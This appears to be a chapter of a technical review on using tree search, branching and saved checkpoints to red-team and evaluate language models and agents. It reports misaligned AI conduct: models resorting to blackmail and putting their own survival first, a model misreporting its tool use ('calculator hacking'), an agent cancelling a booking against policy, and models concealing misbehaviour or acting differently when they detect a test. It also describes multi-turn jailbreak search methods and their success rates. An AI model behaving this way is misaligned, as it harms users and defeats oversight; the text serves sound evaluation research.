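*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025; first published as *Siege*) uses breadth-first search, which extends every surviving conversation by one turn before going deeper. A judge scores each reply from 0 for a refusal to 10 for a fully harmful answer. The search adds up each conversation's scores, keeps the conversations with the highest totals, and discards those that stay at zero. It also shares information from each branch with the others.

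Tempest used 44 to 52 queries per request, in conversations of at most five turns. It got harmful answers to 100% of 100 test requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo, 97% from GPT-4 and 92% from Llama-3.1-70B. These models are now long out of date. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) repeated the test on ten newer models and found attack success rates from 42% to 100%. The tree search made little difference for the weakest models. Mistral Large 3 gave harmful answers to all 100 requests after a total of 115 queries, so the first message nearly always worked. GPT-OSS 20B gave harmful answers to 78 requests, and testing it took 8,038 queries. Models also have to write each message and judge each reply, so Young's 31,208 target queries were part of about 97,500 model calls, which cost roughly $2,400.

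The second design is Monte Carlo tree search, the algorithm that found near-collisions between aircraft. *DAMON* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to conversations with five models. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose the next kind of message from a menu. The reward is 1 if the judge finds a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. The search never permanently discards a branch, because its bonus for rarely tried choices keeps growing while a branch is neglected. After each turn, the algorithm also sends the target the harmful request itself, so $N$ simulated conversations of up to $T$ turns can take $2NT$ queries.

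On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, MUSE succeeded 37.8% of the time on average across five models, compared with 20.9% for the best earlier multi-turn method tested. Its success rate ranged from 6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, both now outdated.

It is unclear how much the tree contributed. Yan and colleagues' ablation removed one kind of message at a time, which cut the attack success rate on HarmBench by 5 to 7 percentage points, but it left the tree search in place. Until the search finds its first failure, every branch has an average reward of zero, so the search picks whichever branch it has tried least. If the tester wants only one failure, the search ends just as the rewards begin to distinguish between branches. The tree is more useful for collecting further failures, which Yan and colleagues used to train models to be safer.

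The third design, DialTree, uses the tree only to train the tester model (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025, *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*). During training, the tester model proposes four messages at each point, for up to five turns. The search discards malformed and off-topic messages, then keeps a random 32 of the remaining conversations. A small safety classifier gives a reward of 1 to each conversation that contains a harmful answer, and reinforcement learning makes the successful choices more likely.

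One tree takes up to $4 + 16 + 64 + 128 + 128 = 340$ replies from the target. Training used 500 requests ten times each, so it could have taken up to 1.7 million replies. Each reply took little compute because the training target had only a billion parameters. The trained tester then holds a single conversation with each new target, without a tree, and needs about 2.8 queries on average. Across 12 target models, it succeeded on an average of 81.5% of HarmBench requests. Its success rate was 71% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 53.5% with GPT-OSS 20B. Most of the 12 models were current or recent when the paper appeared, but newer models have since replaced them.

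### Does searching beat sampling more?

A fair test gives both methods the same number of queries. Zhou and Arel came close by restarting GOAT ten times per request. GOAT is a simpler method that follows one conversation at a time. With 60 queries, it succeeded on 91.6% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 87.9% with GPT-4 and 91.0% with Llama-3.1-70B. Tempest's success rate was eight or nine percentage points higher on the first two models but only one point higher on Llama, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 requests.

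The figure of 60 queries also includes all ten of GOAT's attempts on every request. GOAT's first attempt succeeded on 46.6% of requests with GPT-4. If it had stopped each request at its first success, it would have needed at most $0.466 \times 6 + 0.534 \times 60 \approx 35$ queries on average, compared with 48 for Tempest.

Zhou and Arel also report that Tempest's success rate with GPT-4 rose from 41% with one branch to 97% with five. But more branches mean more attempts. Five independent attempts that each had a 41% chance would succeed 93% of the time, even without pruning or sharing between branches. The real figure would be lower because some requests are harder than others, but this ablation still can't show how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from trying more often.

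In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several methods 120 attempts per request. PAIR repeatedly revises a message using the target's replies, and TAP does the same but organizes the revisions in a tree and prunes branches. Both search for one effective message instead of extending a conversation. The table shows success rates averaged over three versions of the tester.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Independent sampling | Red-TTT |
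|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% |

Independent sampling easily outperformed both feedback methods, including on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model. I don't think this shows that tree search is worse in general, though. In 5 of the 24 underlying comparisons, PAIR or TAP did worse with 120 attempts than a single attempt did. The tester model had only 7 billion parameters and may have been too weak to learn from the replies, or the baselines may have been poorly configured.

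Red-TTT uses the same feedback to update the tester model's parameters between rounds, and it beat independent sampling in all 12 settings. Hu and colleagues compared the number of attempts in one setting, where independent sampling needed about 17 times as many to match Red-TTT. A weak tester seems to benefit more from training on feedback than from reading it.

DialTree's ablation found a similar result. Guo and colleagues trained one tester on trees with two branches per turn and another on separate conversations. Across ten targets, the tester trained on trees succeeded 77.3% of the time on average, compared with about 68.7% for the other. The trees also needed fewer queries. A full five-turn tree produces 32 conversations from 62 replies, because the conversations share their early turns, while 32 separate five-turn conversations need 160. However, repeated training runs of DialTree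 differed by several points, with a standard deviation of 3 to 11 on the closed models, so one lucky run could account for part of the gap in success. Pruning mattered more than branching, since removing the format and topic filters reduced average success on three targets from 76% to 51%.

Another approach, Progressive Diverse Population Sampling, searches over the target's replies to one fixed request (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026, *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*). It starts 1,024 replies, stops each after 64 tokens, and keeps 256 that are fluent and different from one another. It then extends those, selects again, and repeats this until 16 or 64 complete replies remain. It measures fluency by the model's own probability for the text and difference using the model's internal activations, so the tester needs access to both.

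Across four older Llama and Qwen models, the 16 replies selected by the search included a harmful one for 83% of requests, compared with 45% for 16 ordinary replies. This comparison overstates the search's advantage, because the search generates up to 94,000 tokens to produce its 16 replies. That is enough for 184 full-length ordinary replies, and 64 ordinary replies already reached 70%. The version that selects 64 replies provides stronger evidence for the search, since it reached 96%, about the same as 1,024 ordinary replies, with roughly a fifth of the tokens.

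### Failures that look harmless until late

Yan and colleagues argue that harmless early turns can set up a later failure, so a search that prunes the least harmful branches may discard conversations that would have ended in one. In DialTree's conversations, the share with a fully harmful answer rose from 26% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth, so many failures came only after a few turns.

In the five-turn search with $w = k = 4$, suppose one conversation leads to a failure at the last turn but looks no different from the rest until then. The search keeps 4 of 16 conversations after each of turns two, three and four, so this one survives with probability $(1/4)^3$, or about 1.6%. If its early replies look safer than average, the search will almost certainly drop it. Splitting had the same problem with the two queues, where most runs that reached the early levels were of the wrong kind.

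In Young's results, Kimi K2 Thinking resisted 58 of the 100 requests and GPT-OSS 20B resisted only 22. A search stops early when it succeeds, so the searches against Kimi should have taken more queries, but they took 2,804, about a third as many as those against GPT-OSS 20B. One explanation is that Kimi gave flat refusals, which scored zero, and the searches ran out of branches. Kimi's 42% failure rate would then partly reflect how early the searches ended.

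DialTree's random pruning avoids this bias. In a full tree, any conversation that stays on topic has a 1-in-2 chance of being kept after turn three and a 1-in-4 chance after turn four, however harmless it looks. However, the search also keeps many unproductive conversations.

### How searching multiplies the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and each mistake is independent. A search that scores 68 replies has a $1 - 0.99^{68}$, or about 50%, chance of at least one false alarm. A model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on about half of the requests. Independent sampling has the same problem, but pruning makes it worse because the search extends the conversations that the judge overrated.

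Real judges make enough mistakes for this to matter. Young compared two judges on 500 conversations, and they disagreed on 106. Only the main judge flagged 74 of these as harmful, and only the second judge flagged the other 32. This doesn't show which judge was right, but Young accepts that the reported success rates may be somewhat too high. The main judge, DeepSeek V3.1, also wrote the tester's messages and was one of the ten targets. In MUSE, the judge agreed with human reviewers 88.8% of the time.

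A tester model trained against a judge can also learn to trigger false alarms. The classifier that rewarded DialTree wrongly flagged 27% of harmless requests in one benchmark. Guo and colleagues therefore measured final success with a different judge, GPT-4o, and counted only its highest harmfulness score as a success. Hu and colleagues had a separate Gemini judge rescore one version of their tester's results, and Red-TTT still came out ahead.

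A second judge can remove most false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the example, requiring both judges to flag a reply would reduce the chance of a false alarm from 50% to 0.7%. But two language models may well misread the same replies, and rescoring can't recover a failure in a branch that the search dropped because of the first judge's score. *ProbeLLM* largely avoids the problem by using only questions whose answers it can check, but this rules out most questions about harmful behaviour.

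### Rewarding different failures

A search that rewards only success tends to find the same failures repeatedly. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) applied Go-Explore, an algorithm that keeps an archive of visited states, to red-teaming an agent. Making the search five times larger raised the number of successful attacks to 54, but all were of the same four types the smaller search had found. When the agent had a filter that blocked some kinds of attack, every successful attack was of a single type.

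*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) discounts near-duplicates with a version of the effective sample size. If $n$ equally weighted successes each share a fraction $\rho$ of their distinguishing components with every other, they count as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

different ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, 54 successes count as about two. *ProbeLLM* illustrates its goal with a simpler rule, which gives no further credit once a kind of failure has enough examples. With a cap of five per kind, 54 failures of four kinds would score at most 20. Its search divides the budget between questions on new topics and variations on questions that have already caused failures.

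The search itself can also encourage diversity. In *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a language model to predict how conversations will unfold and train it partly to produce varied outputs. In DialTree, more branches made the training conversations less alike, but only up to a point. A measure of shared wording fell from 0.55 with one branch per turn to 0.16 with four, then rose to 0.27 with eight.

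Diverse failures are also more useful for fixing the model. Hajra and colleagues trained models on the harmful replies that each sampling method found. Afterwards, attacks succeeded 24% of the time against models trained on the diverse set and 36% of the time against models trained on ordinary samples.

### What a success rate under search measures

The success rate depends on the search as much as on the model. For GPT-OSS 20B, Guo and colleagues report 3.5% with TAP and 53.5% with DialTree on the same requests. Young reports 78% with Tempest on a different set of requests. The success rate can also rise with more attempts. DialTree's average across four targets rose from 85.1% with one attempt to 99.5% with five.

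*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) distinguishes what a model can produce under repeated sampling from what it produces in a single instance. If each attempt has only a 7% chance of causing a failure, 50 independent attempts have about a 97% chance of causing at least one. Even the 7% would apply to messages from a tester model that is trying to cause a failure, which few users try to do.

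The replication's results are probably far above the failure rate in ordinary use. Young describes them as an upper bound on vulnerability, but they aren't a strict one, because a better search could find failures that this one missed. The tester also can't reweight them to estimate the ordinary failure rate without knowing how often real users would send messages like the search's.

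## Does branching from the middle of a run improve tests of AI agents?

Testers can also branch ordinary conversations, in which the user isn't an attacker. In *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026) describe DIVERT, an IBM Research system that does this for customer-service agents. They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a particular goal, the agent answers using the company's tools and policies, and a program checks the result.

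DIVERT works in four steps:

1. Run each task from the start several times, and save a snapshot before every customer message.
2. Show a language model a finished conversation and have it choose the customer message that, if changed, would most alter the agent's behaviour without changing what the customer wants.
3. Generate three alternatives to that message, and keep the one whose meaning is least similar to the original.
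4. Restore the snapshot, send the new message, and let the conversation continue to its end. Later branches can start from this new conversation too.

In one airline conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a reservation but had no proof of insurance, and the agent correctly didn't cancel it. DIVERT replaced the customer's message with one that gave an insurance confirmation number. The agent then cancelled the reservation, although the airline's records showed no insurance.

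### Cheaper runs or better replies?

Nakash and colleagues added the parts of DIVERT one at a time, with 12 trajectories per task in every version. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from 2025, played both the agent and the customer. The figures are averages over the three companies, which have a mean of about 93 tasks.

| Trajectories per task | Failures per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with a failure |
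|---|---|---|
| 12 full runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full runs, 4 branches with ordinary replies | 15.1 | 75 |
| 8 full runs, 4 branches with directed replies | 15.8 | 80 |
| The same, keeping the least similar of three replies | 16.2 | 81 |

The complete method found 19% more failures per token than full runs. Branching with ordinary replies gave an 11% gain, because a branch doesn't have to regenerate the early messages. However, it found failures in fewer tasks, since these branches only continued conversations that the full runs had already begun. Changing the customer's replies reversed this loss and raised failures per token by another 7%. The final gain of three tasks is small and may be partly due to chance.

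The detailed results suggest that branches fail only slightly more often than full runs. One full run per task failed on 144 of the 278 tasks, or 52%. The reported failure rates and token totals imply that the first two branches per task failed about 56% of the time. In the telecoms tasks, most of the benefit came from using fewer tokens for about the same coverage. Three full runs per task exposed failures in 78 tasks and used 1.2 million agent tokens, while one full run and two branches per task exposed failures in 79 tasks and used 745,000.

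Reusing the shared prefix reduces the number of tokens by at most a constant factor. The prefix made up 35% of a branch's tokens in the airline tasks, 43% in the shop tasks and 58% in the telecoms tasks, so even unlimited branches could reduce the number of tokens in the telecoms tasks by a factor of at most 2.4. DIVERT doesn't offer the larger reductions of splitting, because it selects messages that could change the agent's behaviour instead of states that are closer to the failure.

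Directed replies might help more when a failure depends on something customers rarely write. These tests can't show that, because the agent failed about half the time anyway.

The simulated customer may also have caused some of the failures, since a customer who asks for the wrong thing can make a task fail even if the agent handles the request properly. An AI judge found that 25% of the changed messages in the airline tasks didn't pursue the customer's stated goal, compared with 28% of the original messages, so branching didn't make this problem worse.

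### From branches to an overall failure rate

A failure rate measured on chosen branches is conditional on the prefix and the tester's reply. Suppose in 100 of 1,000 ordinary conversations, a customer mentions insurance that isn't on record. The tester resumes each of these 100 with a message that gives a false confirmation number, and the agent wrongly cancels the booking in 60 of them.

To get an overall rate, the tester also needs to know what customers would normally write. Suppose that 5% of customers in this position would give a false number. After any other reply the agent wrongly cancels 2% of the time, and in the other 900 conversations it never does. The overall failure probability is then

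$$\mu = 0.10 \times (0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.02) = 0.0049,$$

or about 0.5%. The branches alone give 60%. Pooling all the trajectories would give about 65 failures in 1,100, or 5.9%, which is still 12 times too high.

This calculation requires the tester to record:

- how many runs started, and how many met the condition for branching
- how many branches came from each prefix, so that a prefix with more branches doesn't count for more
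- how often ordinary users would send each kind of reply.

DIVERT's snapshots store each branch's parent, the chosen turn, and the old and new messages, but not the probability that an ordinary customer would send the new message. The probability of its exact wording would be too small to be useful, so the tester would have to group replies by kind, such as "gives a false confirmation number", and assume that the agent reacts similarly to all replies in a group. If the simulated customer replies as usual after the restart, the tester doesn't need this probability, and the accounting is the same as in splitting.

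The decision to branch must also depend only on what happened up to the branch point. Suppose a run fails if two coin tosses both land heads, which has a probability of 25%. After each run finishes, a tester branches from just after the first toss if the run failed, and restarts from the beginning if it didn't. The new runs will fail $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac14$, or about 31%, of the time instead of 25%. DIVERT has the same problem because its language model reads the whole conversation, including the ending, before choosing where to branch.

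Branches from the same prefix, like repeated runs of one task, provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Suppose half of all prefixes lead to failure 40% of the time and the other half never do. If a tester runs ten branches from each of ten prefixes, the 100 branches estimate the average failure rate about as precisely as 31 independent runs.

A simpler approach is to estimate the overall rate from the full runs alone and use the branches only to find failures. In the version with eight full runs and four branches, the estimate would then use two-thirds of the trajectories.

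### Rewinding an audit

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, lets the tester return to an earlier point in a run and try something else. One language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and simulates the user and the tools. The model under test responds, and a third model judges the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In a pilot, Anthropic used 111 written instructions to test 14 models for behaviours such as deception and encouraging delusions.

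In an example from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode who wants to empty their savings that night and drive to Nevada. If the model urges them to talk to someone first, the auditor can return to an earlier point, leave out the savings, and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. Only the auditor remembers the first attempt, and it can use what it learned. Because the auditor deliberately makes later branches different from earlier ones, their results can't serve as repeated samples of ordinary use.

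*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared audits of up to 30 turns without rewinding to audits of 235 turns with rewinding, which typically produced five to nine branches. On all three models tested, the worst branch showed more concerning behaviour than the unbranched audit.

We would expect part of this increase just from taking the worst of several attempts, and the longer audits also had almost eight times as many turns. The experiment didn't compare the branches with an equal number of separate audits, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from rewinding.

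The branches were also less realistic than audits that used extra computation for revision instead. In these, Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor repeatedly revise each message, using feedback from a copy of the model under test, to make it look more like real use. They then showed a copy of the model an audit and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the copy chose the revised audits 28% of the time, but even the most realistic branches only 18% of the time. An audit indistinguishable from a real conversation would be chosen 50% of the time. Branching was better at eliciting bad behaviour, but realism matters if models behave differently when they recognize a test.

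### Continuing real conversations with a new model

A tester who wants to estimate the overall rate of misbehaviour can start from a representative sample of real conversations instead of choosing promising ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers pick random user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. AI graders then measure how often the replies contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model to check their forecasts.

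OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It reports that its forecasts of misbehaviour rates typically differed from the real rates by a factor of 1.5. For the 13 misbehaviours whose rates changed by at least that factor, the forecasts correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts.

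The forecasts did less well when compared with the assumption that rates would stay the same. For GPT-5.4, they were more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but no better on average. They were more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2.

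Simulated conversations that continue from real prefixes have the advantage of looking much like real conversations. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones. It recognized about 99% or more of traditional test cases as tests.

However, the method doesn't make rare failures easier to find. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The rates are also per reply, so they don't show how many conversations contain a failure.

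### Histories that the model would not have produced

A conversation that began with an old model may be one that the new model would seldom have reached. Suppose the old model misunderstands the user's request in 10% of conversations. Once that has happened, the new model's next reply is harmful 5% of the time, and otherwise it is harmful 0.1% of the time. A test that uses the old conversations gives a rate of

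$$0.10 \times 5\% + 0.90 \times 0.1\% = 0.59\%.$$

If the new model misunderstands only 1% of requests, its actual rate will be about 0.15%, a quarter of the estimate. The estimate can also be too low. If the new model gets into a kind of trouble that the old model never did, the old conversations contain no examples of it, and testing more of them won't reveal it. This is a particular concern for path-dependent failures, because the new model writes only one reply and never has to continue from its own earlier mistakes.

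In principle, importance sampling could correct the estimate by reweighting the prefixes, but in long conversations a few prefixes would tend to get most of the weight. It also couldn't recover prefixes missing from the sample.

Williams and colleagues measured this bias by having GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's conversations and its own. The rates in the two cases differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the largest forecasting errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came from differences between the test software and the production system. These results are encouraging, but the two models are closely related, and the bias could be much larger for an agent that takes 100 actions with new tools.

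A model may also react differently to text it didn't write. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario where models sometimes resorted to blackmail. They inserted sentences into the models' written reasoning, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences written by the researchers, by other models, or by the same model in another context had little effect on how often blackmail occurred. When the researchers instead resampled the model's reasoning until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail disappeared. A tester who pastes in a history from elsewhere might therefore underestimate how much a similar history would affect the model if the model had written it itself.

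*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the same problem in a safety test. The test gives a model one of 500 transcripts in which an AI has already misbehaved, presents the transcript as the model's own history, and checks whether the model continues the misbehaviour or admits it. A misaligned model that could tell the transcript was not its own might admit to the fake misbehaviour and still conceal its real misbehaviour.

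### Which step made the difference?

Resuming a run many times from successive steps can also show which step decided the outcome. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning on ten difficult mathematics problems. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 144 sentences, and generated 100 continuations from each sentence up to the point where the answer was nearly certain. They measured a sentence's importance by comparing the final answers when the model kept the sentence with the final answers when it wrote something with a different meaning.

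Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that did calculations. A calculation may be essential to the answer, but if the plan makes it almost inevitable, the model will usually do it again after the researchers remove it.

Macar and colleagues dealt with this by removing an idea repeatedly until it stopped coming back. In the blackmail scenario, statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after a few attempts, and removing them hardly changed the outcome. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. The most alarming sentence in a transcript may therefore not be the one that caused the failure.

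These experiments take more work with agents because each continuation involves further actions. *ReplayRCA* (2026) reduces the work by testing one proposed explanation at a time. An AI model reads a failed run, picks a step, and suggests a different action. The test resets the environment to just before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the agent continue on its own. It repeats this several times and scores the suggestion by how often the agent succeeds.

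Each branch needs repeated runs because a single continuation can be misleading. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses branches to train coding agents, describes a run in which the agent fixed a bug at turn 12. In a branch from that turn, the agent made a more aggressive change that broke another feature. The method gives the original edit full credit for the difference. But if a step had no effect and the agent succeeded half the time either way, one run with the step and one without would still have different results half the time. Training can average out this noise over many examples, but a tester trying to explain one failure can't. Even with 100 continuations with the step and 100 without, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance.

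The tester should also restart the run without changing anything. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that blaming a failure on earlier events requires actually rerunning the agent with a changed history and measuring how well replays match the original behaviour. If an unchanged restart succeeds more often than the original agent did, for example because a server has recovered, the tester can't credit the whole improvement to the new action.

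These experiments estimate the chance of failure from each prefix, which is the ideal progress score for splitting. But 100 continuations are too few for rare failures, so resampling is more useful for explaining a failure already found than for discovering a rare one.

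## Can an agent's run be saved, restored and replayed?

Splitting, branching and resampling all require the tester to return an agent to an earlier step and let it continue under the same conditions. This is easy with a chatbot, because the tester only has to resend the conversation up to that step. An agent working on a computer also edits files, starts programs and contacts other services, and deleting the later messages from its conversation doesn't undo those actions.

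### What a snapshot has to hold

A complete snapshot of an agent's run includes:

- the conversation, the agent's instructions and settings, and any notes or summaries it keeps
- every file it could have changed, including packages installed outside its working folder
- running programs and the contents of their memory, such as a web server that the agent started ten steps ago
- databases
- the clock
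- the state of every random number generator
- the state of outside services, such as mailboxes, bank accounts and websites.

These parts must all come from the same moment. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeltaBox* that if a tester restores only the files, a program that is still running will hold in memory file contents that no longer exist. If the tester restores only the program, it will work on files that have changed since it was saved.

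Testers have to decide separately how to restore the clock and the random number generators. If the clock shows the real time, an agent restored a day later may find that its login has expired, or infer from the jump in time that it is being tested. If ten copies of a run restart with their random number generators in the same state, they all get the same numbers, which defeats the purpose of making copies.

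### What saving and restoring costs

A run is easiest to save and restore when the environment is a simple program, like the simulated companies that DIVERT's customer-service agents work for. The tester can write the program's data to a file and load it again later. When an agent has a whole computer, testers commonly either start again from the original files and repeat every action, save the agent's running processes along with its files, or save an entire virtual machine.

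Dong and colleagues timed these methods on agents searching for fixes to real software bugs. The agents saved their state about 26 times per search and restored it about 28 times.

| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Original files, then repeat every action | 0.31 s (once) | 14.2 s |
| Running processes and a copy of the files | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| Virtual machine (Firecracker) | 0.65 s | 2.57 s |
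| Virtual machine (CubeSandbox) | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| Virtual machine (E2B) | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Repeating every action takes longer the further the run has gone. DeltaBox is much faster than the other methods because it saves only what has changed. On average, a step changed about 12% of the agent's memory and 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox also keeps a frozen copy of the agent's process ready to duplicate, and saves while the agent waits for the language model's next message. Memory use from these frozen copies grew by a factor of 4.7 within 28 checkpoints when old ones weren't removed. Unlike a virtual-machine snapshot, DeltaBox doesn't restore files outside the task's own folder.

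The differences matter most for searches that save at every step. E2B spent about 42% of its total time saving and restoring. A thousand one-second snapshots would add only 17 minutes to a 15-hour attack on a simulated network, but the tester would have to save every machine in the network at the same moment.

Another option is to keep a log of each command and its result. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used such logs on its platform for running agents in sandboxes, or isolated test environments. A single unit of the platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day. When an interruption stopped the software controlling an agent, the sandbox survived. The system then rebuilt the run from the recorded results instead of executing the commands again, which avoided repeating commands that should run only once.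 DeepSeek has since moved the controlling software to machines that aren't subject to these interruptions, so it no longer needs to rebuild runs this way. Recorded results stop being useful once a branch issues a command that isn't in the log.

### SPROUT

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that resumes coding agents from saved states. The system saves a checkpoint after every turn, where a turn is one message from the model, the commands in that message, and their results.

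SPROUT can't restore the agent to the middle of a turn. Suppose the model sends one message with three commands: edit a file, run the tests and save the change. After the first command runs, the file has changed, but the model has already chosen the other two commands and hasn't seen any results, so there is no conversation at that point from which it could make a new decision.

To resume a run, SPROUT starts a new, lightweight virtual machine from the saved disk, restarts the agent's tools, and loads the conversation up to the same turn. It never saves the machine's memory, because everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on the disk. Every command must finish before the turn ends, and the agent may not run programs in the background. The machines in one of the benchmarks had 8 GB of memory, so saving all of it after each of 100 turns could take up to 800 GB. But under these rules,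 a tester can't test an agent that needs to leave a server running.

Each checkpoint stores only the parts of the disk that changed during the turn, and each branch writes its own changes separately. Liu and colleagues don't report how much time or storage each checkpoint takes. In their tests on 113 long software tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% in a single attempt and 68.1% in at least one of four fresh attempts. With SPROUT, which restarted failed runs from up to seven earlier points, it solved 85.8% and used 46% as many tokens as the four attempts. Across five models, SPROUT used 32 to 52% as many tokens as four fresh attempts.

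Restoring the state accounts for only part of this success. The model also read the test results of its failed attempts and used them to write the first turn of each new branch. Without that turn, GPT-5.6 Luna solved only 49.6% of the tasks. Someone estimating how often an agent fails would have to leave that turn out, because the agent wouldn't write it in an ordinary run.

### What no snapshot can undo

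A snapshot covers only systems the tester controls. If the agent has emailed a customer, paid an invoice or edited a public website, restoring its computer doesn't undo those actions.

A restored agent may also repeat an action it has already taken. In *ACRFence* (2026), agents restored to just before an irreversible action, such as a transfer at a simulated bank, repeated it in all ten trials. The bank checked for duplicates by reference number, but an agent that writes its request again can give it a new number. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents that keep memory and state over time offered any way to roll back.

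*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is designed instead to reverse the changes an agent makes to outside systems. Before the agent deletes rows from a remote database, for example, Planarian saves a copy of them. To go back, it undoes the changes in reverse order, and it rejects any request that it has no way to undo. Saving and restoring made tasks take 1 to 3% longer.

This works only if nobody else is changing the same data. Planarian also can't give each branch its own version of an outside service unless the service offers that, so it wouldn't be enough for splitting, which needs many independent copies. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed, even if the agent can send an apology afterward.

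Systems built to help agents finish their work may also deliberately change what the agent remembers. After a rollback, Planarian lets the agent keep its memory of the failed attempt. The system in *Returning to Development States* (2026) restores the machine but gives the agent a fresh conversation. Both choices can help an agent succeed, but neither continues the original run, so a tester can't treat the results as samples of how that run might have gone.

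Simulated services avoid the problem of outside effects. If the bank is a small program inside the sandbox, the snapshot includes its accounts, and each branch gets its own bank. But simulated services are less realistic. A simulated bank may have no fraud checks, other customers or strange error messages, and a simulated web contains only the pages that somebody put there. These differences can matter a great deal, as they did in OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour.

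A good compromise is to run a private copy of real software, such as a mail server, inside the sandbox. The software behaves as it would in normal use, but the tester still has to simulate the people who send and answer the mail.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

An agent restored from a perfect snapshot may still take a different next action. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of coding agents can diverge even at temperature 0.

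The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 once more. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

Language models add up huge quantities of such numbers, in an order that depends on how busy the server is. The server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*. The programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), called *kernels*, divide up the sums differently for different batch sizes so that the whole processor stays in use. This slightly changes the probability of each token. If two tokens are almost tied for most likely, the model may pick a different one, and everything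 it writes afterwards can change.

Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token they split, and 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" while 8 gave it as "New York City". Two of the 1,000-token answers chosen at random had less than an 8% chance of matching in full.

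Thinking Machines Lab showed that a model's calculations typically give exactly the same result when the whole batch of requests is the same. But users can't control which other requests are batched with theirs, so the same request can give different results each time. People often attribute the variation to the GPU's many processors finishing their work in a different order, but the lab found that that isn't the usual cause.

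Restoring a run can change how the model's sums are rounded. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model groups its sums differently when it reads a text all at once than when it reads part of it and writes the rest token by token. An agent resumed from a saved conversation may have to reread its own earlier messages, so it could diverge from the original run even on an otherwise idle server.

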